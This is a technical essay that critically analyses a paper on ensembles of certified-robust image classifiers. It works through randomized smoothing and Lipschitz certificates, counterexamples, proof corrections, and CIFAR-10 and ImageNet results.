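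### The Gaussian certificate is less strict about large gaps

The Lipschitz certificate gives a radius proportional to the prediction gap, so a limit on the gap also limits the radius. Smoothed classifiers usually get the Gaussian certificate instead, whose radius doesn't scale linearly with the gap.

This certificate also applies to an average of smoothed classifiers. Averaging the members' smoothed scores gives the same result as smoothing one base classifier that picks a member at random for each noisy copy, using the ensemble's weights as probabilities. Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for random base classifiers as well as deterministic ones.

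With ten classes and r = 0.8, the construction that reaches Proposition 3's bound has nine members, each with a top score pA of 0.9 and a different runner-up with pB = 0.1. Their average has pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The gap rises by 11%, from 0.8 to 0.889, but the two-sided radius, which uses both pA and pB, rises by 39%, from 1.28σ to 1.78σ. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0, cutting the runner-up from 0.1 to 0.011 increases this radius much more than the Lipschitz one.

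No other ten-class ensemble whose best gap is 0.8 can gain more. The average has the highest top score and the lowest runner-up score that the proof of Proposition 3 permits. The members, meanwhile, have the smallest Gaussian radius possible for a gap of 0.8, because their two scores lie symmetrically around one half, where Φ⁻¹ is flattest. The same reasoning gives the best case for other gaps (still with ten classes):

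| Members' gap | Average's gap | Rise in gap | Members' radius | Average's radius | Rise in radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 178% | 0.25σ | 0.98σ | 286% |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 44% | 0.67σ | 1.29σ | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 11% | 1.28σ | 1.78σ | 39% |
| 0.98 | 0.989 | 0.9% | 2.33σ | 2.69σ | 16% |

From the first row to the last, the possible gain in the gap shrinks by a factor of 40, but the possible gain in the radius falls only by about half, from 0.72σ to 0.37σ. The gain in the radius goes to zero very slowly as the gap approaches 1. So the claim that robust members leave almost no room for improvement describes the Lipschitz certificate well, but the two-sided Gaussian certificate much less well.

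(These are best cases, and they need nine members whose runner-ups are all different. With just two of the nine, the average's runner-up has a score of 0.05 and the radius rises by 14%.)

### Under the usual certificate there is no gain at all

Most evaluations use the one-sided shortcut, σΦ⁻¹(pA), instead of the two-sided radius. In the example with r = 0.8, pA is 0.9 both before and after averaging, so the one-sided radius stays at 1.28σ despite the careful arrangement of runner-ups.

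An average of smoothed classifiers can't beat its best member at any input, whatever the weights or the number of classes, even when the members disagree on the top class. The ensemble's pA is a weighted average of the members' scores for one class, and none of those scores can exceed the best member's pA.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the one-sided procedure as certifying class A against all the other classes merged into one. This turns every problem into a two-class problem, and by Proposition 3 the largest possible gain for K = 2 is zero.

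An ensemble can appear to do better than a single member because it uses more samples. If six members each process 100,000 noisy copies, the ensemble has 600,000 samples, which tightens its confidence bound on pA. When every copy gets the same class, the certified radius rises from about 3.8σ to about 4.2σ. A single member would get the same increase from 600,000 copies of its own, so the gain doesn't come from averaging.

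The limit also doesn't apply to smoothed ensembles such as those in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023). There, the averaged network picks a class for each noisy copy of the input before the share of copies in each class is counted. The ensemble's pA is therefore not an average of the members' pA values and can be higher than all of them.

Voráček certified a single network with both radii on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using σ = 1. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the one-sided procedure and 0.61 with the two-sided one. This 22% improvement involved no ensemble, so a comparison between an ensemble and its members should use the same radius for both. Voráček notes that the difference appears where pA is small, so the result is not evidence that trained networks would see the 39% gain at a gap of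 0.8.

The two-sided radius needs a second confidence bound, an upper one on pB. Voráček splits the permitted 0.1% error probability between the two bounds and finds that the exact split hardly matters. Delattre and colleagues object that this split is invalid because the class counts depend on one another. They start from a correction that divides the error probability among all the classes, which loosens the bounds considerably when there are a thousand classes. To tighten them, they group unlikely classes together, which typically leaves only three to five groups.

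Voráček's split seems valid if the top class is chosen from a separate, earlier sample, as in the usual procedure. The true runner-up is then fixed. The rival with the highest count has appeared at least as often as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high, and using it is at least as conservative. The objection applies when the same sample is used both to choose the top class and to bound its score, because choosing the largest of many noisy counts tends to overestimate that score.

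## How similar sensitivity across classes limits the gain

The limits in the previous section assume one Lipschitz bound for every class of every member. If members' scores are more sensitive to input changes for some rival classes than for others, averaging can enlarge the certified radius without changing the prediction gap.

Suppose all members predict class A. For member j and rival i, let rⱼ(i) be the lead of A over i, and let sⱼ(i) be the class-pair sensitivity for A and i. Rival i can't overtake A within a distance of

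Rⱼ(i) = rⱼ(i) / sⱼ(i).

(The factor of 2 from r/(2L) is missing because sⱼ(i) already covers the movement of both scores.) The member's certified radius Rⱼ is the smallest of these distances. The class with the smallest distance need not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score can have a smaller distance if its score can rise quickly.

Suppose an ensemble has two members and three classes, A, B and C. Both members give the scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so A leads both B and C by 0.4. The first member has sensitivity 1 for rival B and 4 for rival C. The second has 4 for B and 1 for C.

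| | Radius against B | Radius against C | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The average still leads by 0.4, but its sensitivity for each rival is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so its radius is 0.4/2.5 = 0.16, which is 60% more than either member's. If all four sensitivities are 4 instead, the average's sensitivity is 4 and the radius stays at 0.1. If the members' sensitivities are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the average's radius is 14% larger than either member's.

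The 60% gain doesn't depend on the size of the gap. With leads of 0.9 instead of 0.4, ensembling raises the radius from 0.225 to 0.36, again by 60%. When the gaps are already large, ensembling can't widen them much, but members can still compensate for each other's sensitivities.

### When an average beats its best member

The average's radius against any one rival lies between the two members' radii against that rival, for the same reason as in the scalar formula for uniform sensitivity. So if the same rival limits both members' radii, the average's radius can't exceed the better member's. If both members in the example had sensitivity 1 for B and 4 for C, each member's sensitivities would be as uneven as before, but the average's radius would be 0.1.

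Suppose an ensemble has two members, and the better one has its smallest radius against a single rival class. Some weighting of the two has a larger certified radius than the better member exactly when the other member has a larger radius against that rival. In that case, giving the other member a small weight raises the smallest radius. It may lower the radii against other rivals, but those start out larger, so they stay above the old minimum if the weight is small enough.

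With randomized smoothing, a separate radius can also be computed against each rival class. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines this radius by replacing pB in the Gaussian certificate with that rival's smoothed score. It proves that the radius is never smaller than the standard one, which covers all rivals at once. Because the noise level is the same for every class, the radius is always smallest against the runner-up.

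The share of images that can be certified depends heavily on which rival classes are considered. Using ordinary noise training with σ = 0.5, Xin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classes that networks often get wrong. At radius 0.5, they certified 22.3% of the images when a change to any other class counted as a failure, and 50.4% when only a change to one chosen class counted.

### Proposition 7

Petrov and colleagues bound the gain for two members that agree on the top class. The members may have any class-pair sensitivities, but their certificates must be balls in the same norm. The bound uses these quantities:

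- r₁ and r₂ are the members' prediction gaps, that is, their smallest leads.
- M₁ and M₂ are the members' smallest class-pair sensitivities, each taken over all rivals of A.
- Δ is the largest amount by which any class-pair sensitivity exceeds the smallest one in the same member.

Let R be the ensemble's certified radius. Proposition 7, as the main text states it, says that

R − max(R₁, R₂) ≤ 1/min(M₁, M₂) − min(r₁, r₂)/(min(M₁, M₂) + Δ).

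To prove this, suppose first that the ensemble's certified radius R is larger than both members' radii. The second member's radius is smallest, at R₂, against some rival class. Against that class, the ensemble's radius is at least R, which is greater than R₂. The ensemble's radius against that class also lies between the two members' radii, so the first member's must be at least R. Therefore R can't exceed the first member's largest radius against any rival class. By the same argument with the members swapped, R can't exceed the second member's largest radius.

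Because scores are normalised, member j's lead over any rival class is at most 1. Its sensitivities are at least Mⱼ, so its radius against any rival is at most 1/Mⱼ. R can't exceed this limit for either member, so it is at most 1/max(M₁, M₂).

The proof also needs a lower bound on the better member's radius. Every lead in member j is at least rⱼ, and every sensitivity is at most Mⱼ + Δ. Both members' radii are therefore at least min(r₁, r₂)/(max(M₁, M₂) + Δ). Subtracting this from the upper bound on R gives

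R − max(R₁, R₂) ≤ 1/max(M₁, M₂) − min(r₁, r₂)/(max(M₁, M₂) + Δ).

The version in the proof has max(M₁, M₂) where the main text has min(M₁, M₂). Both are true, but the proof's version is tighter because the right-hand side shrinks as M grows.

The published proof also has a small error. It applies the upper bound on R to every ensemble, although the argument for that bound works only if the ensemble beats both members. Suppose all leads are 0.4, and the first member has sensitivity 1 for every rival while the second has 4. Their radii are 0.4 and 0.1. The intermediate step (equation 25) then limits the gain to at most 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. But the equal-weight average has a radius of 0.16, a gain of −0.24, and putting all the weight on the first member gives a gain of 0. The final bound is still correct because its right-hand side is never negative, so it holds whenever there is no gain.

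In this example, the main text's version allows a gain of 0.6 and the proof's version allows 0.15. The example also contradicts the paper's remark that Δ = 0 makes all the members equally sensitive. Δ is 0 here, but one member is four times as sensitive as the other, because Δ measures only how much each member's sensitivity varies across its own rival classes.

### How tight the bound is

If M₁ = M₂ = M and Δ = 0, the bound is (1 − r)/M, where r is the smaller gap, so it falls to zero as r approaches 1. A larger Δ loosens the bound, because a member with a large gap may still have a small radius against one competing class, and another member could then increase the certified radius. The bound is therefore close to zero only if the gaps are large and Δ is small.

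Here are the values for the examples with three classes:

| First member's sensitivities | Second member's sensitivities | All leads | Members' radii | Average's radius | Actual gain | Bound on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.36 | 0.135 | 0.775 |
| 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
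| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.025 |

In the first row, the bound is 15 times the actual gain. In the fourth, the bound allows the radius to more than double, but averaging adds nothing. Sensitivity is uniform in that row, so the gap bound from the previous section also applies, and it allows a gain of only 0.0375. The bound in the table is loose mainly because the proof replaces every lead in the upper bound with 1. The proof also lets the ensemble match a member's largest radius against any rival, although the ensemble's own radius is its smallest across rivals.

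Petrov and colleagues conclude from Proposition 7 that averaging helps significantly only if the members aren't robust. This conclusion is sound when Δ is close to zero, but the bound is too loose to support it for members with very uneven sensitivities. In the second row, raising the leads from 0.4 to 0.9 tightens the bound slightly, but the actual gain more than doubles.

### Sufficient conditions for a gain

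Proposition 8 describes one situation in which averaging does help. Two members agree on A but have different runner-ups, B for the first and C for the second. Every other class has a low score, which formally means that both members score it below any score that either of them gives B or C. Some choice of weights then beats both members if

R₁(C) > R₂(C) and R₂(B) > R₁(B).

In words, each member's radius against the other's runner-up must be larger than the other's own radius. For example, let the two members' scores for A, B, C and a fourth class D be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0), with sensitivity 1 for B and C. Ignoring D, each member has a radius of 0.3, and their average, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), has a radius of 0.4.

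These conditions also assume that the runner-up is the class that limits the radius most, which may not be true if a lower-scoring class has much higher sensitivity. If both members have sensitivity 10 for D, whose score is zero, then D limits each member's radius to 0.6/10 = 0.06. The average has the same limit, so averaging gains nothing even though both inequalities still hold.

For averaging to increase the radius, the members must have different most dangerous rivals, but they can share a runner-up. If both members have the scores (0.6, 0.21, 0.19) and the complementary sensitivities from the first example, B is the runner-up in both, yet averaging raises the radius from about 0.10 to about 0.16.

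Petrov and colleagues call their conditions limiting and expect them to be rare unless training deliberately pushes members towards different runner-ups.

### Are robust classifiers equally sensitive to every class?

The argument that robust ensembles gain little assumes that robust classifiers have large prediction gaps and a small Δ. Petrov and colleagues say both are likely, because a large certificate requires a large gap and similar sensitivities ensure that different classes get certificates of similar size. They don't test either claim directly.

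The claim about gaps is true only when sensitivity is held fixed. For example, a member with a sensitivity of 0.1 for every rival class has a radius of 1 even though its gap is only 0.1. The paper notes that smoother classifiers tend to have smaller gaps.

The claim that sensitivity is similar across classes is true by construction for smoothed members, because their uniform Lipschitz bound makes Δ zero. All the trained ensembles in Petrov and colleagues' experiments consist of smoothed members, so the experiments couldn't have revealed any variation in sensitivity. The actual smoothed scores may well be less sensitive for some class pairs than for others, but the standard certificate can't use this difference.

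For other kinds of robust classifier, the closest evidence comes from research on class-wise robustness, or whether images of some classes are easier to attack than others. Much of this work concerns adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Two papers from 2020, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* and *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training produces larger differences between classes than standard training. *WAT* (2023) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, had an average accuracy of 46% under attack but only 23% on its worst class.

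Smoothed classifiers are just as uneven. Jin, Huang and colleagues certified a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025). With noise level σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 42.8% overall and 20% for the worst class. With σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the figures were 23.4% and 2%. Each class had only 50 images, so 2% is a single image, and taking the lowest of ten noisy figures somewhat exaggerates the difference. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also found that accuracy becomes more uneven across classes as the noise level rises.

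A robust classifier's certificates differ in size across classes, but this doesn't show that the classes differ in sensitivity. In the smoothed networks every class has the same sensitivity bound, so the differences in certified accuracy must come from the smoothed scores.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks. Its score for an image is √(π/2) times the difference between the true class's output and the highest output among the other classes, or zero if the network misclassifies the image. The score depends on a "temperature" setting that rescales the network's outputs without changing any prediction, so it can't be a proven radius at every temperature. Although the paper calls the score a certified bound, it is safer to read it as a measure of the prediction gap.

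They report that more robust networks treat classes less equally. The difference between the best and worst class ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 and tended to be larger in networks with higher average scores. But relative to the average score, the most robust networks are more equal. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, is between 0.105 and 0.142 for the five networks with the highest average scores and between 0.177 and 0.327 for the other twelve. This result fits the view of Petrov and colleagues better than the finding they report does.

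All of these comparisons are between images of different classes, whereas Δ compares the rivals of a single predicted class. The closest evidence on rivals in adversarially trained networks comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022). *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* attacked such a network on CIFAR-10 without choosing a target class, and the network assigned the altered images to some classes much more often than to others. Rivals are therefore not equally dangerous, although the experiment can't separate the effect of high sensitivity from that of a small lead.

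Even large differences in sensitivity between rival classes help an ensemble only if its members are weak against different rivals, and the evidence suggests that robust networks share their weaknesses. Shah and colleagues compared 17 networks trained by a variety of methods, and the weakest class was "cat" in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four. They attribute this to the images, since cats and dogs look alike. If "dog" is the most dangerous rival for a cat image in every member, averaging can't beat the best member on that image, however uneven the sensitivities are. A shared rival seems to me the more likely obstacle for members trained in the same way, though none of these papers compares the most dangerous rivals of several networks on the same image.

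Training can deliberately make ensemble members differ. Xin and colleagues trained a network to resist having its predictions changed to one chosen class, which raised the share of images certified against that change from 50.4% to 92.4% with no loss of overall accuracy. Two members trained against different rival classes could complement each other, but only under a certificate that treats each rival class separately. Under the usual one-sided certificate, their average couldn't have a larger certified radius than the better member on any image.

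## What happens when members disagree, and what was measured

Averaging can add only a limited amount to a certified radius, and it can shrink the radius, even to zero, when the members predict different classes.

Suppose two members give two classes the scores (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). One predicts class 1 with a gap of 0.4, and the other predicts class 2 with a gap of 0.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ensemble's score for class 1 is

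0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which leaves 0.5 for class 2. The classes tie exactly, so the gap is zero, and the certified radius r/(2L) is zero too, however small L is.

Petrov and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that weights with this effect exist whenever at least two members predict different classes. If all the weight shifts gradually from one of these two members to the other, with any other members at zero, the ensemble's prediction changes from one class to another. Its scores change continuously, so two classes must tie for the top score at some point. With two classes, the tie occurs when each member's weight is proportional to the other member's gap, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 here.

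An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie shrinks the gap almost as much. If w is the weight of the member that predicts class 1, the ensemble's gap in this example is |0.6 − w|. This is below 0.4, the smaller of the two members' gaps, for every w between 0.2 and 1, which is four fifths of all possible weightings. Equal weights give a gap of 0.1, a quarter of the smaller member gap.

Disagreement occasionally helps. If two members give the scores (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49, 0.51), each has a gap of 0.02. Their equal-weight average, (0.255, 0.49, 0.255), predicts the class that both ranked second, with a gap of 0.235. Petrov and colleagues describe a case of this kind, so their concluding remark that a gain requires all members to share a top class is too strong.

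It is nearly right for robust members, though. Suppose two equally weighted members disagree and the larger of their prediction gaps is r. At least one member ranks another class above the ensemble's choice, so it adds nothing to the ensemble's lead over that class. The other member's lead over that class can't exceed its top score, which is at most (1 + r)/2. Since each member has half the weight, the ensemble's gap is at most (1 + r)/4, which is larger than r only if r is below one third.

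### What agreement on the top class guarantees

If every member predicts class A, the ensemble's prediction gap is at least the weighted mean of the members' gaps (Proposition 5), and so at least the smallest of them. This is because the ensemble's lead over any rival class is the weighted average of the members' leads over that rival, and each member's lead is at least as large as its own gap. The bound holds whether or not the members share a runner-up.

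Proposition 6 extends the guarantee to members with different sensitivities. Take a change δ that every member certifies. For each rival, δ can reduce a member's lead by no more than the lead itself. Average these inequalities with the ensemble's weights, and the same is true of the ensemble, so it certifies δ as well. The proof of Theorem 4 used this step for the runner-up alone. Applying it to one rival at a time removes the need for a shared runner-up or uniform sensitivity. (The two-sided Gaussian radius is still an exception, as the earlier example with radii of 0.58, 0.66 and 0.54 showed.)

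Agreement also rules out any gain in accuracy at that input. If all members predict A, so does the ensemble, even when A is wrong. An ensemble can correct a member's mistake only where the members disagree, which is also the only place where it can lose robustness to a change that all of them certify. Petrov and colleagues see this as another instance of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They suggest enforcing agreement on the top class as a practical way to avoid the loss of robustness, but full agreement would also eliminate any accuracy gain from averaging.

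The conflict is less serious than it sounds, because members that disagree can't all be right. If an ensemble of equally sensitive members has a smaller prediction gap on an input than every member does, at least one member is predicting the wrong class. Losing the certificate for a wrong prediction does no harm, so the only real loss is the certificate of any member that was right.

### The experiment on trained networks

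Petrov and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurs using publicly released networks that Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. They used six ResNet20s (20-layer image networks) at each of three noise levels, σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, for CIFAR-10, and three ResNet50s at σ = 1 for ImageNet. The networks in an ensemble differ only in their random training seed, and each learned from images with the same level of noise that smoothing later adds.

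Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network separately, then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. All members of an ensemble share one noise level, so comparing their prediction gaps is the same as comparing their Lipschitz radii. They evaluated each CIFAR-10 ensemble on 1,000 test images and the ImageNet ensemble on 500.

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble never had a larger gap than its best member, at any noise level. On ImageNet it did so for 7 of the 500 images, or 1.4%, and each time it stayed far below the limit in Proposition 3. The opposite outcome, a smaller gap than every member, was more common:

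| Ensemble | Images where the ensemble beats every member | Images where it falls between the members | Images where it is worse than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.4% | 88.4% | 10.2% |

These losses are far rarer than the 43.2% among randomly generated ensembles, as you'd expect from networks that usually agree. None of the 1,000 images showed a gain, which makes a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely but doesn't rule out gains entirely.

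ImageNet has more of both extremes, but the experiment can't separate two possible explanations. With a thousand classes, there are more ways for members to disagree and more possible runner-ups. This ensemble also has three members instead of six, which makes it easier for the ensemble to do better than its best member or worse than its worst.

Petrov and colleagues also report average gaps:

| Ensemble | Ensemble's gap | Best member's gap | Worst member's gap | One fixed member's gap | Images where the ensemble beats the fixed member |
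|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 47.6% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 43.2% |

The best and worst members can be different networks for every image. No single network has an average gap of 0.89 at σ = 0.25, and nobody could deploy the best member without knowing in advance which one it will be. The fair comparison is with the fixed member. (The results for the other members are similar, according to the paper.)

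Petrov and colleagues conclude that picking one of the networks is better for robustness than using the ensemble. They write that the ensemble has the smaller average gap in all four cases, although at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 the two averages are equal to two decimals. The other differences are small. The largest, measured by the Lipschitz radius, is on ImageNet, where the average falls from about 0.36 to 0.34.

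Proposition 5 shows that when all members agree on an image, the ensemble's gap is at least the mean of the members' gaps. So if the ensemble's average gap is below that of its typical member, the whole difference must come from images where the members disagree, and at least one member is wrong on each of those.

In the last column of the table, the ensemble loses to a single member on more than half of the images in every case, but this can happen without any overall loss. Suppose six members agree on the top two classes of an image, five with a gap of 0.95 and one with 0.35. The ensemble's gap is their mean, 0.85, so five of the six members have a larger gap than the ensemble. When most gaps are close to 1 and a few are much lower, a typical member will exceed the mean on most images. That would also explain why the ensemble's share is lowest at σ = 0.25, where the gaps are largest.

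### Two ambiguous images

Petrov and colleagues show two of the worst cases in detail. One is a CIFAR-10 image that some of the six networks (at σ = 1) classify as a horse and the others as a deer. The networks' prediction gaps average 0.19 and the smallest is 0.09, but the ensemble's gap is only 0.0069. The least robust network has a Lipschitz radius of about 0.056, while the ensemble's is 0.004.

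The other is an ImageNet photograph of an overskirt. The three networks give three different wrong answers. Every member has a gap of at least 0.21, while the ensemble's gap is 0.0076. Under the usual one-sided certificate, the ensemble would abstain on both images. With a gap this small, its top score can't be above 0.504, and 100,000 noisy copies aren't enough to prove that such a score exceeds one half.

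In response to their own finding, Petrov and colleagues say that people would probably hesitate over these images too, and that changing a couple of pixels might make someone see a deer instead of a horse. If so, a tiny gap may be a sign of better calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier makes predictions with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

The overskirt image supports this reply better than the horse image does. Three networks each gave a wrong class a clear lead, and in their average the top class had almost no lead. A calibrated classifier should behave this way on an image it can't identify. But both images were hand-picked. Testing the idea would require comparing confidence with accuracy over a whole test set, for the ensemble and for each member, which the paper doesn't do.

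If the reply is right, a nearly equal split between horse and deer may be the correct output for an ambiguous image. In the main result, the number of images on which the ensemble has a smaller gap then can't be read as a count of its failures.

### More noise lowers both gap and sensitivity

The theory treats a member's gap and its sensitivity as separate quantities, but Petrov and colleagues point out that they tend to fall together. Their CIFAR-10 results show this clearly. Raising σ lowers the Lipschitz bound L = √(2/π)/σ, and the fixed member's average gap falls with it:

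| σ | Lipschitz bound L | Average gap | Lipschitz radius at that gap | Radius if the gap had stayed at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Quadrupling the noise divides the sensitivity by four, but the radius grows only 2.4 times because the gap shrinks by about 40%. (The networks differ between rows as well, since each set learned from its own noise level.)

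Some link of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier predicts A at one image and B at another, with gaps r₁ and r₂, and the images are a distance d apart. Between them, the lead of A over B must fall from at least r₁ to −r₂ or lower. A lead can change by at most 2L per unit of distance, so

r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2Ld.

A classifier with low sensitivity can't have large gaps on both sides of a nearby boundary. At σ = 1 this limit applies only to images less than about 1.25 apart, so it probably explains little of the measured fall. A simpler reason is that heavy noise hides the details that distinguish the classes, so the network assigns noisy copies of an image to several classes.

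Networks designed to have low sensitivity have a similar problem. If L is fixed at 1, the prediction gap alone determines the radius. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained under this constraint without attention to its gaps may be certifiable but useless, because its certified radii are correct but close to zero.

Petrov and colleagues infer from the link that the real gains from averaging are probably even smaller than their bounds allow. Proposition 3 doesn't support this inference, because smaller gaps leave an ensemble more room to improve. With six members, averaging can close at most five twelfths of the distance from the best member's gap to 1. That allows an average gain of about 0.05 at σ = 0.25 and 0.18 at σ = 1. The ensembles gained nothing over their best members at either value of σ.

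At σ = 1, the ensemble didn't beat its best member on any image, even though that member's gap averaged only 0.57, so large gaps weren't what held these ensembles back. The more likely reason is that networks trained in the same way tend to agree on both the top class and the runner-up. When they do, the ensemble's gap can only fall between theirs. The CIFAR-10 results also can't show that gains shrink as members become more robust, because there were no gains at any noise level.

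### What a comparison of gaps leaves out

The prediction gap determines the Lipschitz radius but not the Gaussian radius. Switching to the usual one-sided certificate strengthens the case against averaging when the measure is average certified radius.

Let p be the smoothed score of an image's true class. The image contributes σΦ⁻¹(p) to the ACR if p is above one half and zero otherwise. This contribution is a convex function of p, since it is flat up to one half and then rises ever more steeply. When an ensemble averages smoothed classifiers, its p is the weighted average of its members' p, so by convexity its contribution can't exceed the weighted average of theirs. This holds for every image, so the ensemble's ACR can't exceed the weighted mean of its members' ACRs, and therefore can't exceed the ACR of its best member.

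For example, if two members give the true class 0.999 and 0.8, their radii are 3.09σ and 0.84σ, with a mean of 1.97σ. Their average gives it about 0.9 and has a radius of only 1.28σ. (This assumes exact smoothed scores.)

Certified accuracy can rise even as the prediction gaps fall. Suppose there are three images, two classes and three members smoothed with σ = 1. Each member gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on two images and 0.2 on the third, and each is wrong on a different image. Every member has a gap of 0.6 on every image. The equal-weight ensemble gives the true class 0.6 on all three images, so it classifies them all correctly, but with a gap of only 0.2.

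| | Gap | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.2 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | 0.6 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |

The ensemble scores worse than every member on every image by the measure that Petrov and colleagues use. Yet it is the only one of the four classifiers that classifies every image correctly, and it has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2. The measure compares gaps without checking labels, so it counts each member's confident mistake as robustness and the correction of that mistake as a loss of robustness.

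This matters for the real experiment because the networks are often wrong. Horváth and colleagues certified single ResNet20s of the same kind on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Even at radius zero, the networks were certifiably correct on only 77.4% of the images at σ = 0.25, 65.2% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1. On ImageNet, their single noise-trained ResNet50s at σ = 1 reached at most 43.6%. On the remaining images, the networks either predicted the wrong class or abstained. So at σ = 1, roughly half of the gaps in the comparison belong to predictions that certified accuracy would count as failures.

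Counting the radius of every wrong prediction as zero, as the ACR does, would avoid this problem. Repeating the experiment this way would require the labels of the test images but no new networks, and could show whether the ensembles lost certificates for correct predictions.

Petrov and colleagues also smoothed before averaging, whereas Horváth and colleagues averaged networks of the same kind first and found clear gains. The order alone can't explain the difference in results. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* that averaging the smoothed scores gives the same result as smoothing the averaged scores, unless the averaged network first picks a class for each noisy copy.

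## Why averaging before smoothing can enlarge the radius

That choice of a class for each noisy copy is what lets a smoothed ensemble beat all of its members. Certifying an input takes four steps:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the input.
2. Run every member on the same noisy copy and average their outputs.
3. Record only the class with the highest average.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often each class wins.

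The ensemble's pA is the share of noisy inputs on which it picks the top class, and its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), as for a single network. The formula needs no new proof because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier.

Suppose three members each choose class A on four out of five noisy copies, and each misses a different copy. An average of smoothed classifiers counts each member's choices separately and then averages the counts, which gives A a share of 0.8. If the members vote on each copy instead, A wins all five, because at least two members choose it every time. Separate counts lose the information about which copies each member got wrong, so Petrov and colleagues' limits on averaging already certified classifiers don't apply to voting on each copy.

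Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, call this order Ensemble-before-Smoothing. To apply their theory about averages of smoothed scores to it, they treat the ensemble's share of wins as approximately equal to the average smoothed score. In the example above, the share of wins is 1 and the average smoothed score is 0.8, so the approximation leaves out the gain from averaging before smoothing.

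In step 2, Horváth and colleagues average the networks' raw outputs, which aren't normalised and so have no limit on their prediction gaps. The lack of normalisation evidently isn't the source of the gain, because averaging normalised scores worked about as well. In their tests with ten ResNet110s on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, averaging raw outputs gave an ACR of 0.541, averaging normalised scores gave 0.540, and a plain majority vote gave 0.529, compared with 0.450 for a single network.

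A gain isn't guaranteed, though, because it depends on how the members' errors overlap. Suppose three members each have pA = 0.8, and exactly two of them are wrong on 30% of the copies while all three are right on the rest. Each member is still wrong on only 20% of the copies, but the majority is wrong on 30%, so the radius falls from 0.84σ to 0.52σ.

### Three members that err independently

Suppose there are two classes, and three members each choose A on a share p of the noisy copies, independently of each other. The majority chooses A if at least two members do, which happens on a share

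p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

of the copies. For p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The table compares one member with the majority vote:

| Member's pA | Majority's pA | Member's radius | Majority's radius | Rise in radius | Rise in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.25σ | 0.38σ | 50% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.84σ | 1.26σ | 50% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 2.33σ | 3.43σ | 48% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.999997 | 3.09σ | 4.53σ | 46% | 0.2% |

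The last two columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether robust members gain from being combined. The Lipschitz radius grows only as fast as the gap, so members with pA = 0.99 gain 2% under that certificate. They gain 48% under the Gaussian certificate, because the vote cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, which Φ⁻¹ converts into a much larger radius.

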